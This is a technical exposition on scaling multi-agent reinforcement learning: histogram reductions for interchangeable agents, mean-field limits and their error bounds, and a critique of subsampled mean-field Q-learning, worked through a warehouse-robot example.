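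They also assume *filter stability*: if an agent starts from two different beliefs, then takes the same action and receives the same observation, the total variation distance between the beliefs falls to at most $1-\rho$ times its previous value. The agent can then act on only its last $m$ observations and actions. At $\rho = 0.5$, reducing the distance a hundredfold takes seven steps, and an agent with two actions and two observations has 8,192 possible histories of that length. At $\rho = 0.1$, it takes 44 steps, and there are about $10^{26}$ histories. Each agent has its own table, so 20 agents need 20 tables of 8,192 histories rather than one table of $8{,}192^{20}$.

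The agents learn at the same time, each from its own observations and actions, and reach an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium for a fixed starting distribution. The guarantee covers deviations to policies that use the full history, not just the last $m$ steps. The number of samples is quasi-polynomial and doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents, as long as the agents visit the relevant histories often enough.

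| Source | What the agents learn | Products over agents in the bound | Communication in training | Communication in execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, revealing observations | Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium | yes | all observations and actions | none, or a shared random number |
| Liu and Zhang, scheduled sharing | Nash equilibrium of a team | yes | all agents' data | the schedule |
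| Liu and colleagues, learned messages | team optimum, net of message costs | yes | the schedule, chosen messages and some extra actions | the schedule and chosen messages |
| Jordan and Kamgarpour | Nash equilibrium of a team or potential game | no | none | none |

The warehouse doesn't fit the last row, because the priority affects where every robot goes next. The warehouse satisfies the revealing condition, but the bound includes the number of joint states, $5^{1001}$. Scheduled sharing would largely remove the communication limit that makes the warehouse difficult. With a one-step delay, the dispatcher would receive the zones of all 1,000 robots at every step, although it is supposed to see at most 50. Because robots rarely change zones within a step, it would know almost exactly where the fleet is.

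## Interchangeable agents: replacing the joint state with a histogram

Even a dispatcher that sees every robot at every step has $5^{1001}$ joint states to plan for. Most of the detail in those states is unnecessary because the robots are identical. If 600 of them are in zone 2 and 400 in zone 3, it doesn't matter which ones are where.

### When the labels don't matter

Agents are interchangeable if applying any permutation to their states and actions together leaves the team's reward unchanged and permutes the distribution of the next joint state in the same way. The warehouse robots are interchangeable because the reward averages one function $r_l$ over all of them, and every robot moves according to the same $P_l$.

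The optimal Q-function then doesn't depend on the labels either. This follows by induction on the Bellman updates from an initial guess of zero, which doesn't depend on the labels. If the current guess doesn't depend on them, relabelling the robots in the next state doesn't change the best value available there, because the team can relabel the actions to match. Relabelling doesn't change the rewards or transitions either, so the updated guess also doesn't depend on the labels.

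The Q-function therefore depends on the robots only through the number in each zone taking each action. Dividing those 15 counts by $n$ gives the histogram. A Q-table over histograms is exact. Anand and colleagues point out that it goes through the same updates as the full table, with duplicate entries merged.

### Counting the histograms

The number of ways to distribute $n$ identical robots over $d$ cells is

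$$\binom{n+d-1}{d-1} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{d-1}}{(d-1)!} \quad \text{for large } n.$$

For 1,000 robots this gives $4.2\times10^{10}$ histograms over the 5 zones and $1.3\times10^{31}$ over the 15 zone-action pairs. The number of histograms grows polynomially in $n$, with degree one less than the number of cells, rather than exponentially. Doubling the fleet multiplies the second count by about 16,000, whereas it squares the $15^n$ combinations in the joint table.

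The reduced problem is an MDP, so the single-agent sample bound applies to it. Its state consists of the priority zone and the zone histogram, and its action consists of the dispatcher's request and the number of robots in each zone that take each action. The table below uses the same assumptions as the earlier ones ($\gamma = 0.95$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a billion samples per second, no constants or logarithms).

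| Robots | Joint Q-table | Histogram Q-table | Time, joint | Time, histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,625 | 3,000 | 1 second | 0.6 seconds |
| 10 | $1.4\times10^{13}$ | $4.9\times10^{7}$ | 91 years | 3 hours |
| 20 | $8.3\times10^{24}$ | $3.5\times10^{10}$ | 53 trillion years | 81 days |
| 1,000 | $3\times10^{1177}$ | $3.2\times10^{32}$ | $10^{1166}$ years | $2\times10^{21}$ years |

With the histogram, learning is feasible for a fleet of 20 but not for a fleet of 1,000. The robots' actions account for most of the remaining samples. If the robots followed a fixed rule and only the dispatcher learned, the table would have about $10^{12}$ entries, and filling it would take about seven years at the same rate.

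Anand and colleagues bound the number of histograms by $n^{15}$ and recommend the ordinary table when it is smaller, which by their rule means for fewer than 17 robots. But the exact number of histograms never exceeds $15^n$, the number of joint states, so the histogram table is never larger than the ordinary one.

The reduction works best when each agent has few states and actions. With 100 positions and 5 actions per agent, 1,000 agents have about $10^{412}$ histograms. Differences between agents also increase the number of histograms. Anand and colleagues handle these differences by making an agent's type a fixed part of its state. With two types of 500 robots each, the warehouse has $7\times10^{53}$ histograms over zone-action pairs, and if every robot is its own type, the table is as large as the joint one.

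Carrying out the optimal policy can also require coordination. The best plan might be for exactly 500 of the 1,000 robots in zone 2 to move up, and then somebody has to tell each robot whether to move. If each robot tosses a coin instead, the number that move up will typically be off by about 16. The two identical taxis lost a quarter of their reward to the same problem, but in a large fleet the error is a small share of the total.

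### Letting the population go to infinity

Random errors of this kind shrink relative to the size of the fleet as it grows, so theorists often ignore them. They replace the random histogram with the one an infinite population would have, called the mean-field limit. Unlike the histogram reduction, this is an approximation.

The error after one step follows from a short calculation. Given the current state and actions, the robots draw their next zones independently. Let $\bar p_z$ be the average probability of landing in zone $z$. The share of robots that land there has mean $\bar p_z$ and variance at most $\bar p_z/n$, so on average it misses its mean by at most $\sqrt{\bar p_z/n}$. Adding up over the zones gives

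$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mu' - \mathbb{E}\mu'\|_1 \;\le\; \sum_z \sqrt{\frac{\bar p_z}{n}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{|S_l|}{n}},$$

where $\mu'$ is the next histogram and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute differences. For 1,000 robots and five zones the bound is 0.071, which corresponds to about 35 robots in the wrong zone. Halving the error takes four times as many robots.

Over several steps, the old error carries over while new noise arrives. Suppose that one step can stretch the difference between two histograms by a factor of at most $L$, and let $\delta_t$ be the expected difference between the real histogram and its limit after $t$ steps. Then $\delta_{t+1} \le L\,\delta_t + \sqrt{|S_l|/n}$, and if both start from the same histogram,

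$$\delta_t \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{|S_l|}{n}}\,\big(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{t-1}\big).$$

If every agent moves independently of the others, $L$ is at most 1. It is below 1 if the effect of the agents' starting states gradually fades. $L$ can exceed 1 if crowded states attract more agents. The table shows how many agents this bound requires to keep $\delta_t$ below 0.1 with five individual states.

| $L$ | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
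|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 39,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 5 million |
| 1.1 | 1.6 million | $9\times10^{12}$ |
| 2 | $5\times10^{14}$ | $8\times10^{62}$ |

Discounting gives late errors less weight. If $\gamma L < 1$, the discounted sum of the errors is at most $\sqrt{|S_l|/n}\cdot\gamma/\big((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)\big)$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, this condition means $L < 1.053$.

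### A team in the limit

*Mean-field control* is the problem of a team that maximises its average reward in this limit. Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, work out how much a finite team loses by using the solution. A central controller sees the histogram $\mu$ and issues a rule $h$, which gives the action probabilities for each individual state. In an infinite population the next histogram $\Phi(\mu,h)$ is certain, so the Bellman equation has no expectation in it:

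$$Q(\mu,h) = r(\mu,h) + \gamma \,\sup_{h'} Q\big(\Phi(\mu,h),h'\big).$$

Gu and colleagues prove that, for every policy in their class, the value with $N$ agents differs from the value in the limit by at most $C/\sqrt N$. The best policy in the limit is therefore nearly the best for the finite team. This guarantee applies to the team optimum, not just to an equilibrium, so it rules out the bad equilibria of the climbing game.

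The theorem requires

$$\gamma\,(2L_P+1)(1+L_\Pi) < 1,$$

where $L_P$ measures how strongly an agent's transitions respond to the crowd and $L_\Pi$ how sharply a policy may respond to it. At $\gamma = 0.95$, even if the transitions ignore the crowd entirely, $L_\Pi$ has to be below 0.053. Moving the whole population from one state to another could then shift only about 5 per cent of the probability of an agent's actions. A dispatcher that changes its request when the majority moves is far outside this class.

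The constant $C$ can also be very loose. Suppose there are five individual states, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the transitions, rewards and policy do not depend on the crowd. The finite team's value then equals the limit. For 1,000 agents at $\gamma=0.95$, the bound of Gu and colleagues is about 127, although no value can exceed 20.

The method learns the policy by covering the space of pairs $(\mu,h)$ with a grid of spacing $\epsilon$. Since the transitions are deterministic, one visit to each grid point is enough. The grid has on the order of $(1/\epsilon)^{|S_l||A_l|-1}$ points, or $10^{14}$ for five zones, three actions and a spacing of 0.1. The exact count of histograms has the same exponent, but with the number of agents in place of the accuracy $1/\epsilon$.

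The experiments had up to 100 senders sharing a communication link of unknown capacity and losing packets when they overloaded it. Deep PPQ, a deep-learning method, did best with fewer than 35 senders, and the mean-field method did best with more than 40. The discount factor was $\gamma = 0.5$, which gives an effective horizon of only two steps.

### Different types of agents, and agents that see only themselves

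*On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to $K$ types of agents, with $N_k$ agents of type $k$. If an agent's rewards and transitions depend on the joint distribution of types and states, the error is proportional to $\frac1N\sum_k\sqrt{N_k}$, which is $\sqrt{K/N}$ for types of equal size. If they depend on the separate distribution within each type, it is proportional to $\sum_k 1/\sqrt{N_k}$. For 1,000 agents of one type, both expressions equal 0.03. For ten types of 100 agents, they are 0.1 and 1. The second is larger because it adds up the noise in each type's distribution without weighting it by the type's share of the team, as the first does. A condition on $\gamma$ like the one above applies.

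Real agents seldom fall into exact types. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) groups agents that are only roughly alike and bounds how much the grouping adds to a player's possible gain from deviating.

All these policies need the current histogram at every step. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies in Large Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, remove that requirement. In the limit of infinitely many agents, the sequence of histograms is deterministic, so an agent that knows the initial histogram and the team's policy can calculate all the later ones. Each agent acts on its own state and the calculated histogram, without observing the other agents. If the discount factor is small enough, the team's value is still within an error proportional to $(\sqrt{|S_l|}+\sqrt{|A_l|})/\sqrt N$ of the value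 of the best policy with full information.

### The warehouse has a shared source of randomness

The priority zone sometimes slips at random, and each slip affects every robot at once. This common noise doesn't average out, so even in the limit of infinitely many robots, the histogram is deterministic only given the sequence of priority zones.

A dispatcher can follow that sequence, since it sees the priority. Suppose the initial histogram is known, and the dispatcher and robots calculate each later histogram from the priorities so far and act on it. Given the sequence of priorities, the robots move independently. The reward is an average over robots, so the team's expected reward depends only on the expected histogram. This team achieves exactly the value of the limit, $V_\infty$, with any number of robots, even though the dispatcher never observes any of them.

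A dispatcher that sees the whole fleet can do better by reacting to random fluctuations, but not by much in a large fleet. The simplest way to bound the gain is to compare the Bellman updates of the two problems. Mekkaoui and Pham (2026), in *Non-Exchangeable Mean Field Markov Decision Processes with common noise*, use this approach for agents that need not be alike. In the warehouse, one robot's discounted rewards can vary by at most about 203 depending on where it starts and what it does, so $V_\infty$ changes by at most 101 per unit of difference between histograms. For $n$ robots, replacing the random histogram by its mean therefore changes one update by at most $0.95\cdot101\cdot\sqrt{5/n}$. Adding this up over the effective horizon gives

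$$V_\infty \;\le\; V^*_n \;\le\; V_\infty + \frac{4300}{\sqrt n},$$

where $V_n^*$ is the value of the best policy with a full view of the fleet. For 1,000 robots the gap is at most 136, almost half of the largest possible value of 290. It falls below 1 per cent of that value at about 2.2 million robots.

This bound needs no condition like $\gamma L<1$, because the robots never react to each other directly and the reward is linear in the histogram. But the calculation requires an accurate model and the initial histogram, and every robot must do a lot of arithmetic. When this isn't practical, a dispatcher can instead look at a few robots at each step, as Anand and Karmarkar's does.

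### Selfish agents in the limit

A *mean-field game* has the same infinite population, but each agent maximises its own reward. At equilibrium, the policy must be optimal for a single player who takes the sequence of histograms as given, and that sequence must result when everybody uses the policy (Guo and Laurière, 2026, *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*).

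Suppose drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and one that takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of them use it. In the equilibrium of the mean-field game, everyone takes the second road because it is never slower, and the trip takes an hour. The mean-field control solution, which minimizes the team's average travel time, splits drivers evenly between the roads and averages 45 minutes.

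If all players receive the team's reward, every policy is an equilibrium, so the two problems still differ. A single player in an infinite population has no effect on the histogram and therefore none on the team's reward. This is the extreme case of the earlier warehouse calculation, in which one robot's influence shrank in proportion to $1/n$.

A better choice is to reward each agent for its marginal contribution to the team. On the roads, the drivers' average time is $x^2 + (1-x)$. A driver who joins the second road adds $2x$ to the total, made up of $x$ for the driver's own time and $x$ for the delay to others. If each driver's reward counts both, drivers are indifferent between the roads at $x = 1/2$, which is the team's optimum. Guo and Laurière call a game *potential* if the part of each agent's reward that depends on the crowd is a derivative of one common function. When transitions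 don't depend on the crowd and the function is concave, an equilibrium maximises the sum of this function and the average of the rewards that don't depend on the crowd. That sum need not be the team's reward. When each driver's reward includes the delay to others, the sum is minus the drivers' average time, so the equilibrium is the team's optimum. When the reward counts only the driver's own time, the game is still potential, but its equilibrium minimises $x^2/2 + (1-x)$ instead of the average time, which puts everyone on the second road.

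For a finite population, they prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, if everyone uses the equilibrium policy of the limit, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating once there are enough players. The theorem assumes that transitions don't depend on the crowd and that rewards depend on it continuously. It covers only deviations to policies that depend on the player's own state and the time, and it gives no bound on how many players are enough. Because it considers only one player deviating at a time, it leaves open whether a team could do better by changing policies together.

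The converse can fail, and Guo and Laurière refer to known counterexamples in which equilibria of finite games do not converge to mean-field equilibria. One reason is that players in a finite game who can see everyone's states can respond to a single deviator, who would be invisible in an infinite population.

### How large the population has to be

The strongest evidence against relying on the limit is in Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* They measure a policy's exploitability, the most that one player could gain by deviating from it. In a game of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the exploitability of the mean-field equilibrium among $N$ players by a constant times

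$$\frac{H^2\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})}{\sqrt N}.$$

With $L=1$ this is $H^3/\sqrt N$, and with $L>1$ it grows exponentially in the horizon. The paper then constructs a game in which this exponential dependence occurs. Unless the number of players is at least on the order of $2^H$, the mean-field equilibrium has an exploitability proportional to $H$, so a player could gain a fixed fraction of the largest possible total reward by deviating.

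The game has six states and two actions. Each player starts on the left or the right with equal probability and chooses A or B. In the next round, every player goes left or right, and the probability of going right increases steeply with the share of players who are on the right now. If that share exceeds one half by more than a small margin, everyone goes right. The players' choices of A or B don't affect where they go.

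In an infinite population, exactly half the players are on each side forever, and the only equilibrium is to choose between A and B by a fair coin toss. In a finite population, the initial split differs from half by about $1/\sqrt N$, and the imbalance grows at least fivefold every two rounds. With a million players, the initial imbalance is about 0.001, and nearly everyone is on the same side after about nine rounds. With a trillion players, this takes about 17 rounds. From then on, a player who still tosses a coin loses a constant amount per round compared with the best choice.

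Discounting doesn't remove the problem. For games that go on indefinitely, Yardim and colleagues study equilibria with a constant histogram. If $L\le1$ for every policy, the exploitability is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt N$. Without that condition, they construct games for $\gamma$ above 0.71 in which the exploitability shrinks no faster than $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$. At $\gamma=0.95$ the exponent is $-0.074$, so cutting the exploitability tenfold would take about $3\times10^{13}$ times as many players.

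These results are about selfish players, but the drift away from the limit affects teams too. Suppose a team earned 1 per step while its members were evenly split and nothing once they were all on one side. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the value in the limit is 20, but a team of a million that ended up on one side after nine rounds would earn about 7. The condition of Gu and colleagues excludes this game, since here $L$ is about $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$.

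### How hard the limit is to solve

A second objection is that removing the other players from the problem doesn't make an equilibrium easy to compute. Yardim and colleagues show that computing an approximate mean-field equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can find it.

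The problem is this hard even with two rounds and transitions that don't depend on the histogram. For linear rewards, the proof encodes a two-player game in a population, with half the agents representing each player. In the first round, each agent moves to a state that represents one of its player's strategies. In the second round, it receives that strategy's expected payoff against the other half. An equilibrium of the population then gives an equilibrium of the two-player game. In games that go on indefinitely, even finding a histogram that stays constant under a fixed policy is PPAD-complete.

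The hardness for linear rewards comes from conflicting payoffs. If both halves received the same payoff, the largest entry in the payoff table would be an equilibrium, which is easy to look up. So this proof doesn't show that a team's equilibrium is hard to find, although the team optimum may be.

For selfish players, the known efficient algorithms need extra assumptions. One set is that transitions don't depend on the crowd and that rewards are *monotone*, which roughly means that agents prefer to avoid crowds. Another is that each step shrinks differences between histograms and that the reward includes a bonus for randomness, though this bonus shifts the equilibrium. Guo and Laurière also give a condition under which alternating between best responses and the resulting histograms converges, but they describe it as restrictive. For five states, three actions and a horizon of 20, best responses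 would have to change less than $10^{-23}$ times as much as the histograms they respond to.

### What can keep the error under control

The bad cases all require agents to react to the crowd in a way that amplifies small differences. This does not happen in many models, including the warehouse and the games covered by Guo and Laurière's theorem. In these models, the number of players needed is polynomial in the horizon, but it can still be large. At $H=20$, the bound $H^3/\sqrt N$ falls below 0.2 only above 1.6 billion players, ignoring the constant factor.

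*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) bounds the exploitability by a term of order $H^2/\sqrt N$ even when agents react to the crowd. It assumes that the strength of the reaction per step, multiplied by the horizon, is at most a constant $c_0$, so errors grow by a factor of at most $e^{c_0}$ over the whole game. With $c_0 = 1$ and 100 steps, the reaction strength can be at most 0.01 per step. The assumption therefore excludes games in which errors grow exponentially with the horizon.

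A team that watches the real histogram can sometimes correct the drift. *Uniform-in-time convergence and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2026) studies teams with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and common noise, and proves that for every horizon, the optimal control from the limit becomes optimal for the finite team as the team grows. In such problems, a good controller typically pushes deviations back towards the target, so they don't build up. Players in the tipping game can't make this correction, because their actions don't affect which side they go to.

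Guo and Laurière point to policies that take the current population distribution as an input, which they expect to be useful when common noise makes that distribution random. Such policies have to cover many possible histograms, which brings back some of the difficulty that the deterministic limit avoided.

In some games the limit gives the wrong policy, even though a good one exists. In the tipping game, Yardim and colleagues note that a different policy that doesn't change over time has an average exploitability per step of only about $\log N/H$ for long horizons. The population spends nearly all of a long game on one side, so a policy designed for that situation does well. A learner could find such a policy by training on the finite population, but the tipping never happens in the limit.

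## Sampling k agents in place of all n

Training on a finite team captures the random fluctuations that the infinite limit leaves out, but for 1,000 robots even the histogram table is far too large to fill. Anand and colleagues therefore train on a small team. Their algorithm, SUBSAMPLE-MFQ (subsampled mean-field Q-learning), learns the best behaviour for a coordinator and $k$ local agents, then uses it to run a team of any size $n \ge k$. They compare the result with the team optimum, not just with an equilibrium.

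Anand and Qu introduced the idea in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making* (2024), where only the coordinator makes decisions. In SUBSAMPLE-MFQ the local agents also act, which causes problems for the method.

### Learning on a small team and acting in a large one

With $k = 35$, the learner simulates a warehouse with one dispatcher and 35 robots. The reward is the dispatcher's part plus the average over those 35. The learner starts from a Q-table of zeros. In each round it goes through every entry, draws $m$ random next states from the simulator, and averages the best values available there:

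$$Q_{\text{new}}(s_g, s_\Delta, a_g, a_\Delta) = r_\Delta + \frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{a_g',\,a_\Delta'} Q_{\text{old}}\big(s_g^{j}, s_\Delta^{j}, a_g', a_\Delta'\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the group of $k$ robots, $r_\Delta$ is its reward, and $(s_g^j, s_\Delta^j)$ is the $j$-th random next state. The theorem requires about 300 rounds in the warehouse.

The learner can store the values in a plain table or in a histogram table. The number of zone-action pairs is $Z = |S_l||A_l|$, which is 15 here. Anand and colleagues use the plain table when $Z^k \le Z k^Z$ and the histogram table otherwise, although an exact histogram table is never larger than the plain table.

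When the real fleet runs, the dispatcher picks $k$ robots at random, looks up the best plan for that group, and makes the request in the plan. Each robot separately picks $k-1$ others, looks up the best plan for itself and those others, and carries out only its own part. The dispatcher and the robots draw new samples at every step.

This scheme reduces the number of table entries but not the number of messages. With 1,000 robots and $k=35$, the agents read 34,035 zones per step. If every robot instead reported its zone to the dispatcher, and the dispatcher broadcast the five counts, every agent would have the exact histogram after 1,000 messages and one broadcast. The scheme also requires robots to see each other, whereas Anand and Karmarkar's robots see only their own zone and the priority.

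### A crowd that leans 55 to 45

Suppose that in the earlier example of robots that never move, 55 per cent are in zone A and 45 per cent in zone B. The dispatcher gives priority to the zone where most of its sampled robots are, and the team earns the share of all robots in that zone. With one sampled robot, the dispatcher chooses the wrong zone 45 per cent of the time, and with 35 it still does so about 28 per cent of the time.

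A wrong choice lowers the reward by only 0.10 per step, the difference between 0.55 and 0.45. If the crowd is split less evenly, a wrong choice lowers the reward by more but is much less likely.

| Crowd | Cost of a wrong choice | Wrong with 1 robot | Wrong with 35 robots | Average loss with 35 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 0.02 | 49% | 45% | 0.009 |
| 55/45 | 0.10 | 45% | 28% | 0.028 |
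| 60/40 | 0.20 | 40% | 11% | 0.023 |
| 70/30 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.6% | 0.003 |

The intuition behind the method is that sampling $k$ robots gives an average loss of at most about $0.17/\sqrt{k}$, however much the crowd leans. The lean that brings the loss closest to this bound also shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$.

The dispatcher in this scheme discards each sample after using it. If it kept a tally, it would have 350 readings after ten steps and would misjudge which side of the 55/45 crowd is larger only about 3 per cent of the time.

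### The guarantee

Let $\bar r$ be the largest possible reward in a step, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy with a full view of the fleet. The main theorem of Anand and colleagues (Theorem 4.4) states that, from every starting state, the learned policy $\pi_k$ satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi_k} \;\le\; \frac{\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{n-k+1}{2nk}\,\ln\frac{40\,\bar r\,|S_l||A_l||A_g|\,k^{|A_l|+1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}} \;+\; \frac{4}{\sqrt{k}}$$

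with probability at least $1 - 1/(100e^k)$ over the learning. Apart from logarithms, the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$, and for $n$ much larger than $k$ it hardly depends on $n$.

For the warehouse with $k=35$, the right-hand side of the bound is about 3,700, while no value exceeds 290. To bring the bound below 290, the dispatcher would have to sample about 890 of 1,000 robots, or about 9,800 robots in a very large fleet. The theorem is therefore informative about how fast the error shrinks, but not about how good a policy with $k=35$ is. Anand and colleagues note that the bound's dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$ may be loose.

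### Why the error should shrink like one over the square root of k

The argument starts with the average local reward, $\sum_z r_l(z) F(z)$, where $r_l(z)$ is the local reward for zone-action pair $z$ and $F(z)$ is the share of robots in that pair. The average local rewards of two groups of robots with histograms $F$ and $F'$ therefore differ by at most $2\bar r_l$ times the total variation distance between $F$ and $F'$, where $\bar r_l$ is the largest local reward.

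Robots also move separately once the priority is given, so the expected next histogram is a weighted sum over the current one. Moving therefore can't increase the expected distance between the two groups. Adding up the discounted differences over all future steps gives

$$\big|Q_k^* - Q_n^*\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\bar r_l}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(F_\Delta, F_n),$$

where $Q_k^*$ and $Q_n^*$ are the optimal Q-functions for $k$ and $n$ robots, and $F_\Delta$ and $F_n$ are the histograms of the sample and the fleet.

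The distance between a random sample and the fleet shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$. Because the dispatcher never picks the same robot twice, the distance shrinks a little faster as $k$ approaches $n$, which explains the factor $(n-k+1)/n$ in the theorem. The inequality for sampling without replacement comes from *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making*.

It remains to turn an error in Q into a loss of value. The performance difference lemma, a standard identity due to Kakade and Langford, says that

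$$V^{\pi^*}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\Big],$$

where $s$ is a state that policy $\pi$ visits, with later visits discounted. An agent that always takes the best action in a table with errors of at most $e$ loses at most $2e$ in the bracket, since it may overrate its own choice by $e$ and underrate the best one by $e$. The bracket already contains one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the error in Q, and the lemma adds another, which produces the $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the theorem.

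### Two errors that change the constants

The bound on $|Q_k^* - Q_n^*|$ compares *expected* next histograms and does not account for a small group fluctuating more than a large one. Suppose every robot starts in a hall, moves at random into room A or room B, and stays there. The dispatcher then chooses a priority room, and each robot in it earns 1 per step. While all the robots are in the hall, the sample and the fleet have identical histograms, so the bound implies that $Q_k^*$ and $Q_n^*$ are equal. But a dispatcher with a single robot can prioritize whichever room that robot entered and earn 1 per step, whereas a very large fleet has half its robots in each room and averages 0.5 per robot. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the two values differ by about 9.

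The mean-field argument from the previous section fixes this. For fleets of $k$ and $n$ robots with the same histogram, each fleet's best value is at least that of the infinite limit and exceeds it by at most about $\bar r_l\sqrt{|S_l|}/\big(2(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{k}\big)$, so the two values differ by at most about this amount. The final bound keeps its $1/\sqrt k$ rate but has a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

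The second error is in the distance between sample and fleet. The proof bounds the largest error in any single cell of the histogram but uses it to bound the total variation distance, which adds up the errors in all $Z$ cells. For $k=35$ and $n=1{,}000$, the resulting bound is 0.15 with 95 per cent probability, but if the robots are spread evenly over the 15 zone-action pairs, the *average* distance is 0.25. A correct bound on the average is $\tfrac12\sqrt{Z/k}$, which shrinks at the same rate in $k$ but grows with $\sqrt Z$ instead of the logarithm of $Z$.

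### When every robot follows a different plan

The last step of the proof has a more serious problem, which larger samples don't fix. The step uses the fact that the learned plan is the best one in the table. But each robot carries out its own part of a plan that it made from its own sample, so the fleet doesn't carry out one plan.

Suppose half the robots stand near door A and half near door B. Each robot goes through one of the doors, stays in the room behind it for good, and earns a bonus of 0.1 if it used the nearer door. From the next step on, every robot in the priority room earns 1 per step. For any sample with an odd number of robots, the best plan is for everyone to use the door where most of the sample stands. If the whole fleet used the same door, it would earn about 19 in total at $\gamma=0.95$, whichever door it chose.

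But about half the robots draw a sample with a majority near A, and the others draw one with a majority near B. The fleet splits in two and earns about 9.5 however the dispatcher sets the priority. Only the sampling is random in this game, so the loss doesn't come from errors in the learned table. With about 100,000 sampled robots and a fleet of 10 million, the theorem bounds the loss at 5.7, but the actual loss is 9.5, so the theorem can't hold as stated.

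The damage is smaller when robots can switch rooms at every step. A 51 per cent majority for A then grows to about 55 per cent at the next step, then 71 per cent, and then nearly all of the robots. The fleet loses half its reward for a few steps and then recovers. This problem doesn't arise when only a coordinator acts, because there is only one decision maker.

A simple fix is for the dispatcher to draw one sample per step and broadcast its histogram, so that everyone works from the same plan. Anand and colleagues do propose sharing samples, but to reduce the number of random draws. In one variant, the robots form random groups of size $k$, and the members of a group use each other as their sample. The dispatcher then takes the request that most groups recommend. With 1,000 robots in 29 groups, a majority of the groups would misjudge a 55/45 crowd less than 1 per cent of the time, compared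 with 28 per cent for one sample. But each robot follows its own group's plan, so groups can still head for different rooms.

Tasks that require the agents to split up cause the opposite failure. Suppose 1,000 robots stand in the same hall and the team earns 1 only if each of two rooms receives at least 450 of them. The best plan for 34 robots sends 17 to each room. But the robots are all in the same place and their samples look alike, so they all look up the same table entry. That entry holds only one action, so all 1,000 robots go to the same room and the team earns 0. The model excludes this reward because it isn't an average of individual rewards, and the example shows the purpose of that exclusion.

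Larger samples don't help here either, but randomising does. If each robot chooses a room at random with the probabilities implied by the plan, 17 out of 34 for each room, the number in each room will typically be about 16 away from 500, and the team will succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. If the team needed exactly 500 in each room, it would succeed only 2.5 per cent of the time.

### What a larger sample costs

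Anand and colleagues give the sample complexity of learning as $|S_g||A_g|$ times the smaller of $Z^k$ and $Z k^Z$. This is the number of entries in the table and leaves out the $m$ draws for each one. Their proof requires $m$ to be proportional to $k^{3.5+Z}$. For the warehouse with $k = 35$, that is about $10^{39}$ draws per entry in each round, whereas their experiments used 20.

The learner needs far fewer samples if it solves the small warehouse with the best known single-agent method. The number of samples then depends on $k$ just as it would for a real fleet of $k$ robots. Like the earlier estimates, the table below assumes an accuracy of 1 per cent of the highest value and a billion samples per second, and it leaves out constants and logarithms. Its last two columns are for the crowd that never moves.

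| $k$ | Histogram table entries | Learning time | Misled by a 55/45 crowd | Largest average loss for any lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.9\times10^{5}$ | 1 minute | 41% | 0.07 |
| 11 | $1.1\times10^{8}$ | 6 hours | 37% | 0.05 |
| 21 | $5.8\times10^{10}$ | 134 days | 32% | 0.04 |
| 35 | $1.7\times10^{13}$ | 107 years | 28% | 0.03 |
| 101 | $8.9\times10^{18}$ | 56 million years | 16% | 0.02 |

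At $k=35$ there are $6.8\times10^{11}$ histograms over zones and actions, and each needs 25 entries for the priority and the request. Sampling 35 robots instead of 5 cuts the worst average loss by a little more than half but multiplies the learning time by about 60 million. Most of that increase comes from including the robots' actions in the histograms. If the dispatcher and the robots learn in turn, as in the algorithm of Anand and Karmarkar, each side learns while the other's policy is fixed. Histograms over the zones alone are then enough, and there are only 82,251.

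Anand and colleagues emphasise the choice $k = O(\log n)$. The table's size is then polylogarithmic in $n$ (bounded by a power of $\log n$), which they describe as an exponential speed-up over the full histogram method. However, the error falls only as $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. Halving it requires $k$, and therefore $\log n$, to be four times as large, which means raising $n$ to the fourth power. With natural logarithms, a fleet of 1,000 robots gets $k \approx 7$, and halving its error would take a fleet of $10^{12}$. The table can also still be large. With 15 zone-action pairs, $(\ln n)^{15}$ is larger than $n$ for every fleet from 3 robots up to about $10^{26}$.

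There is also no reason for $k$ to grow with the number of robots, $n$. The error depends on $k$ and hardly at all on $n$, so the same $k$ gives about the same accuracy for a thousand robots or a billion. The speed-up comes from fixing the accuracy, and making $k$ logarithmic in $n$ is just one way to let it grow slowly.

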